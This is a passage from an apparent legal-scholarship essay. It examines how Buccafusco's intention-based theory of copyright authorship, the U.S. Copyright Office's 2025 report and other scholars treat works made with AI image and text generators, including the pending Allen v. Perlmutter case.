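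Farah's case is the hardest. She chose her picture for the effect it would have, which is the reason Buccafusco wants judges to look for, and "selection" is one of his words for what authors do. But he means selecting and combining elements, whereas Farah selected a finished picture. A photographer may also keep one frame out of forty, but has usually chosen the angle and the light as well. If Farah had put twelve of her forty pictures in an order that told a story, she could claim the order. A single picture has no order to claim, so her choice makes her the author of either all of it or none of it. The rest of the theory fits better with the conclusion that she authored none of it, although she could find some support for claiming all of it in what Buccafusco says about adoption.

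The same reasoning applies to other media. A person who asks a chatbot for a comforting letter is in Dana's position, while a songwriter who writes a melody and has a program orchestrate it can still claim the melody. Using AI changes less for software, because under the theory most working code has no copyright as a text even if a person types every line.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office would not consider any of the four people authors if they relied on their prompts alone. After an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments, it concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that with generally available technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make users authors of the output (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

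The Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included the elements in the prompt, but also a breed, colouring, pose and expression that were not in the prompt, as well as an incongruous human hand. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes a difference, and compared repeated revision to "re-rolling the dice" (quoted in Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can't Be Protected by Copyright*).

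The Office's position agrees with the theory about Dana and, on the better reading, about Farah, but it is harsher on Emil. The Office treats the features he did not specify as evidence that he lacked control over the output, while under the theory only the features he did specify would matter. This difference may be temporary, since the Office limited its conclusion to current technology. If generators came to follow long instructions closely, Emil would have a better argument under either approach.

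Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works* lists several other ways the Office lets users obtain protection. Users keep the copyright in their own work if it is perceptible in an output, and they can claim copyright in their creative arrangements and modifications of AI material. If Emil drew the fox by hand and had the generator colour it, he could claim copyright in the drawing under both the Office's approach and the theory.

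Goran could do better under current law than under the theory. If he drew an elaborate picture by hand to test his sensor, he could meet the ordinary requirements of originality, creativity and fixation without wanting anyone to see it. Buccafusco would deny him copyright because he had not wanted an audience.

Even where a user counts as an author under the theory, Congress would not have to protect the work. Buccafusco points to fashion, magic and stand-up comedy as fields that flourish with little or no protection. The Copyright Office similarly concluded that nobody had made the case for giving AI output additional protection.

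### Six hundred prompts

Jason Allen's lawsuit could show how judges treat a user who is more persistent in prompting. Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he refined it through more than 600 prompts, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it in December 2022 and turned down two requests to reconsider. Allen sued in September 2024, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer.

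Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares using AI to using a camera. The U.S. Copyright Office replied in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he had generated an array of images and chosen his favourite, and that the result was machine-made. The Office would accept a claim limited to Allen's own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026).

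The comparison with a camera helps Allen only if he did something like what Sarony did when he posed Oscar Wilde and arranged the light. Under the theory, the number of prompts would not matter in itself. If Allen's six hundred prompts only asked for another try, he would be in the same position as Farah, but if each one moved a figure or changed the light, he could have a better claim than Emil. A judge following Buccafusco would therefore ask Allen which features his prompts determined and why he wanted them, much as Buccafusco would have asked Oracle about its code.

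The case was still pending in federal court in Colorado in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early December.

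## How later scholarship extends and disputes the theory

Few scholars have applied Buccafusco's definition of an author to works made with AI. Burk (2020), in *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, By Jackson Pollock*, begins with the debate about AI and cites Buccafusco for the view that intention is central to authorship and for the distinction between categorial and semantic intentions. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Posthuman Copyright*, cites him for the background points that Congress protects fewer works than the Constitution allows and that American copyright law has never worked out a coherent theory of authorship. Most other contributions to the debate start from causation, case law or communication, and so compete with his theory instead of applying it.

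### Causation

Buccafusco gives no test for whether a particular person's behaviour brought about a work. Balganesh proposes one in *Causing Copyright*, arguing that a claimant should have to prove causation, as an accident victim must in a tort suit. A judge would first ask, as a question of fact, whether the work would have existed without the claimant, or at least whether the claimant's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. The judge would then decide whether copyright's purposes justify treating that contribution as authorship. Friedmann, who has criticised the Copyright Office's treatment of AI in a New York University law journal, lists Balganesh's reasons for refusing to treat a contribution as authorship. The claimant may have had too little control over the creative process, or the claim may be out of proportion to the contribution or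 conflate different people's creative choices.

This would help judge claims by users of image generators. Dana's picture of a sad fox would not exist without her prompt, so she caused it in fact, but she had little control over it, and a claim to the whole picture would be out of proportion to three words. Buccafusco's theory also leaves uncertain Farah's claim to the one picture she picked out of forty, and proportion gives a judge a reason to reject it.

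Causation cannot replace intention, though. Balganesh imagines an artist who accidentally knocks over a palette and leaves an attractive design on someone else's canvas. The artist caused the design, and Balganesh notes that current law treats the lack of intention as irrelevant to originality. Under Buccafusco's theory, the design would have no author, because the artist was not making anything for people to look at. A judge could apply both tests, but the outcome would be harder to predict, because the second stage of Balganesh's test depends on copyright's goals, which he calls contested.

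Balganesh (2020), in *Do We Need a New Conception of Authorship?*, pointed out that Napoleon Sarony arranged the scene for his photograph of Oscar Wilde, but a cameraman standing about twenty-five feet away operated the camera. The Supreme Court's leading case on authorship therefore credited someone who had left the mechanical work to another person. Balganesh asked whether the law should stop looking for a tangible link between person and work and adopt a "far more intentionalist" conception of authorship. He left the question open and did not mention Buccafusco, who had proposed such a conception three years before Balganesh spoke.

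### An act and a state of mind

Burk also starts from tort and criminal law, which combine acts with states of mind. For an author, the act is fixing a work in tangible form, and the state of mind is having conceived some original expression. Burk distinguishes this state of mind from the desires and beliefs that matter in criminal law and suggests calling it an "imagination state". Intention is strong evidence of it but not a requirement. Scholars had discussed such mental elements mainly when asking who infringes copyright, as Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer did in their article on volition, *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019).

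Burk illustrates the idea with a fictional Jackson Pollock. Pollock is an author when he flings paint at a canvas, even though he cannot predict the splatters. If he happens to leave a window open and the wind knocks paint onto the canvas, he is not an author, but he is if he sets up the cans and leaves the window open on purpose. If he trips over a ladder or has a seizure, the splatters have no author.

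The two scenes with the window differ only in what Pollock intended, so intention seems to be more than evidence. Burk's real disagreement with Buccafusco is over what an author must intend. Burk requires Pollock to intend to fix some expression, while Buccafusco requires him to intend a mental effect on whoever sees the work. The engineer with the brake pad also imagines a shape and then makes it, so Burk needs an account of what makes something expression, which Buccafusco's mental effects would provide.

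Burk uses a distinction much like Buccafusco's to settle an older dispute. Jane Ginsburg had observed that copyright law takes no account of intention, and David Nimmer had argued that it must. Burk thinks they meant different things by "intention". Pollock has to intend to make a painting but not the particular painting that results.

Burk concludes that authors can make an unforeseen result their own by accepting it, as Pollock did when he kept adding paint until a picture satisfied him. Someone who keeps generating pictures until one satisfies them could claim authorship on the same basis. But Burk also discusses a case in which the court refused protection to a plastic copy of an old metal Uncle Sam coin bank, because it attributed the differences between the two to the plastic and not to any creative choice. A judge could likewise attribute the details that a generator adds to the generator,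 and refuse protection.

Blaszczyk gives another reason for caution. Judge Frank's remark about a clap of thunder, from which Buccafusco took the idea of adoption, has had almost no influence in court. Blaszczyk lists two unreported decisions that quoted the remark, but neither relied on it.

### How much control?

In *How Conceptual Art Challenges Copyright’s Notions of Authorial Control and Creativity*, Buccafusco (2020) warned that if creators have too little control over how a work turns out, the Copyright Office may conclude that they are not its authors, but if they have too much, they may be told that the work is not creative. He advised creators to control the final product but leave room for creative expression.

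The 2016 theory involves no such balancing. Buccafusco defended the authorship of a gardener who could not foresee how the plants would grow, and nothing in his definition makes close control a disadvantage. His later remarks are more naturally read as describing how the law treats creators, not how it should treat them, and on that reading the two positions are compatible. That description fits the Copyright Office's later refusal to accept prompts alone as authorship. If Buccafusco also meant to endorse the demand for control, that demand would supply the missing link between a person's behaviour and a work, but it would make the gardener's authorship harder to defend.

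Friedmann objects that the law does not require the same control from everyone. In his view, the Copyright Office expects AI users to have fully conceived the work and totally controlled its creation, a standard he calls "platonic". Painters and photographers often get copyright without meeting it. He argues that the Beijing Internet Court applied the same standard to a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion but decided that the user had met it.

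The charge is partly exaggerated. The Copyright Office asks for "sufficient" rather than total control, and even Pollock claimed some. He denied that his pictures were accidents and said, in an interview Burk quotes, that he had "a general notion" of what the results would be.

Film directors make a better comparison because they also work by giving instructions. Alexander Lindsay claimed to be the author of underwater footage of the *Titanic*, although he had not operated the cameras. He said he had drawn storyboards with specific camera angles and designed the lighting, and in 1999 a federal court in New York let his claim go ahead. Motoarcă's *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art* (2024) compares him with Kristina Kashtanova, who used hundreds or thousands of prompts to get a satisfactory picture of a comic-book heroine from the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office accepted Kashtanova's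 text and arrangement but refused to protect the images.

Motoarcă thinks both decisions were right. Lindsay could use drawings, speech and gestures with his crew, and he presumably knew how underwater filming worked. Kashtanova could only type words into a system whose workings were hidden, and words leave much of a picture unspecified.

Buccafusco's theory gives less weight to the difference between words and pictures, since written instructions can determine a picture's features. A judge applying the theory could ask the same questions about Kashtanova's prompts and Lindsay's camera angles.

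That would remove the double standard, but Friedmann proposes openly different rules for human and AI-assisted work that favor human authors. Buccafusco's definition does not support this preference, although Congress could still adopt it.

### Must the author be human?

Motoarcă mainly argues that existing law points to the AI itself as the author. The article opens with *The Forgotten Melody*, a very short story by ChatGPT about a girl called Lily who finds an old piano in an attic. Motoarcă had asked for a short story with a title and specified nothing about its content.

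Courts have described an author both as whoever brings a work into existence and as whoever controls its making. Motoarcă argues that ChatGPT best fits both descriptions when it writes a story about a character named Lily. The user did not invent Lily, and the programmers never thought of her or knew that ChatGPT was writing the story. Most English speakers would also deny that either wrote it. Since the Constitution allows copyright only for actual authors, any copyright must belong to the AI. Motoarcă would still leave such stories in the public domain, because they lack the historical character of human art.

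Motoarcă's argument is more convincing as a case against the programmers' authorship than as a case for the AI's. To exclude the programmers, Motoarcă requires a direct connection between an author's mental states and the properties of the work. An AI without mental states would also fail that requirement, and Motoarcă is willing to grant that today's systems have no beliefs or desires. Buccafusco could add that ruling out human authors does not make the AI an author, because a work may have no author.

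Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), attribute any apparent creativity in a machine's output to its programmers or users. In a passage Motoarcă quotes, they call machines incapable of "frolics of their own". They share Buccafusco's conclusion that a machine cannot be an author but, according to Motoarcă, reject the idea that an author must intend to create. Motoarcă replies that programmers only create the conditions for a story, as a coach does for a player's touchdown. Buccafusco's theory supports this reply, because the programmers have not chosen the manner of any particular story.

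Burk draws on *The Death of the AI Author* (2019), by Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, to make the related point that AI systems are part of large networks of human influence. People design the software, choose and format the training data, and judge the results. Their involvement makes the machine look less independent, but it does not identify an author, because someone who formatted training data, for example, made no choices about Lily.

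A machine might even satisfy the requirement of intention. *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (2023), a report on AI in the arts, relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has intentions if people can efficiently predict or explain what it does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, people can explain a move by the Go program AlphaGo by supposing that it wants to win and believes the move gives it the best chance. The report concedes that this is harder with art, because it is usually unclear what an image generator is aiming at or what artistic choices it has. It recommends building systems whose output people can explain as a series of aesthetic choices.

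That difficulty matters less under Buccafusco's theory, because it doesn't matter which particular effect an author wants. Observers would only need to find it useful to assume that the system aims to affect viewers, and they might well if its developers had trained it to produce pictures that people like. Critics of Dennett object that such intentions are merely metaphorical. Even if the intentions are more than metaphorical, Buccafusco's argument from incentives and the words "human being" in his definition would still count against treating the machine as an author.

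Blaszczyk (2023), in *Impossibility of Emergent Works’ Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law*, argues that copyright in purely machine-made output would be a contradiction. Copyright protects the original expression of ideas, and expression requires a human author, so without one there is no work to protect. Buccafusco also denies protection, but he separates what a thing is from who made it, so the output can be a writing even though it lacks an author. Blaszczyk's conclusion depends on defining expression as human, which anyone who thinks machines can express ideas will reject.

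In the later paper, Blaszczyk describes human authorship as an ideology that the law follows in name only. Courts have protected a banana costume and photographs of dental patients' teeth, and the law treats corporations as the authors of what their employees make. Blaszczyk argues that a threshold this low will not prevent copyright in works made with the help of AI, and that talk of human creativity will do little for human authors.

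Buccafusco could accept much of this, since his own requirement is easy to meet. But it would still change some results, most obviously for computer code. It also fits badly with corporate authorship, because his definition requires a human author. The employee would be the author, and the employer could at most acquire the rights.

### Affecting people and addressing them

The legal scholar Abraham Drassinower holds that a work addresses other people, which suggests a reason for requiring human authors that Buccafusco's theory lacks. In a passage that Blaszczyk quotes, Drassinower writes that ideas enter "relations between persons" only as expressions. He compares an unexpressed thought to a bare intention to possess an object, which places no obligation on anyone else. If authorship is a relation between persons, a machine that is not a person cannot take part in it.

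Buccafusco requires only an intended effect, so his theory easily includes composers and abstract painters who have no message. Drassinower could include them only by counting the offer of an experience as a form of address. But a requirement of address would solve the problem that mind-altering drugs pose for Buccafusco's theory, because the maker of an antidepressant changes how patients feel but does not address them through the pill.

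Bruce Boyden's *Emergent Works* (2016), which Motoarcă quotes, proposes the stricter test of whether the supposed author "foreseeably communicated that meaning to the audience". Buccafusco could object that a songwriter whose parody nobody recognises is still an author. Boyden's test would favour Emil, who described his snowy composition in detail and could foresee what it would convey, over Dana, who could foresee little beyond a fox and its sadness.

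A person who asks a chatbot for a comforting letter and sends it to a friend is a harder case for theories based on communication, such as Drassinower's and Boyden's. The sender addresses the friend and can foresee the comfort, but has not chosen the words. Under Buccafusco's theory the sender, like Dana, has no claim to authorship of the letter. Drassinower and Boyden would need something like Buccafusco's distinction between effect and manner, because otherwise sending the letter might be enough to make someone its author.

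### Copying and style

Buccafusco's later essays concern copying. In 2023 he criticised the doctrine of independent creation, which creates a difficulty for his own theory, in which originality depends only on not copying. Emil, for example, may have remembered his composition from a painting without realising it, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as copying.

Buccafusco's *Copyrighting Style* (2025) deals with the infringement of style. Style is difficult for the 2016 theory because it can look like either an effect or a manner of producing one. Long shadows and empty streets are a way of making viewers uneasy, so they seem to be part of the manner, which an author can own. But they are so general that owning them would keep many other painters from producing the same unease. The "total concept and feel" test, which Buccafusco accepted in 2016, makes the problem worse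 because two pictures in the same style can feel alike even if the second painter copied no particular arrangement.
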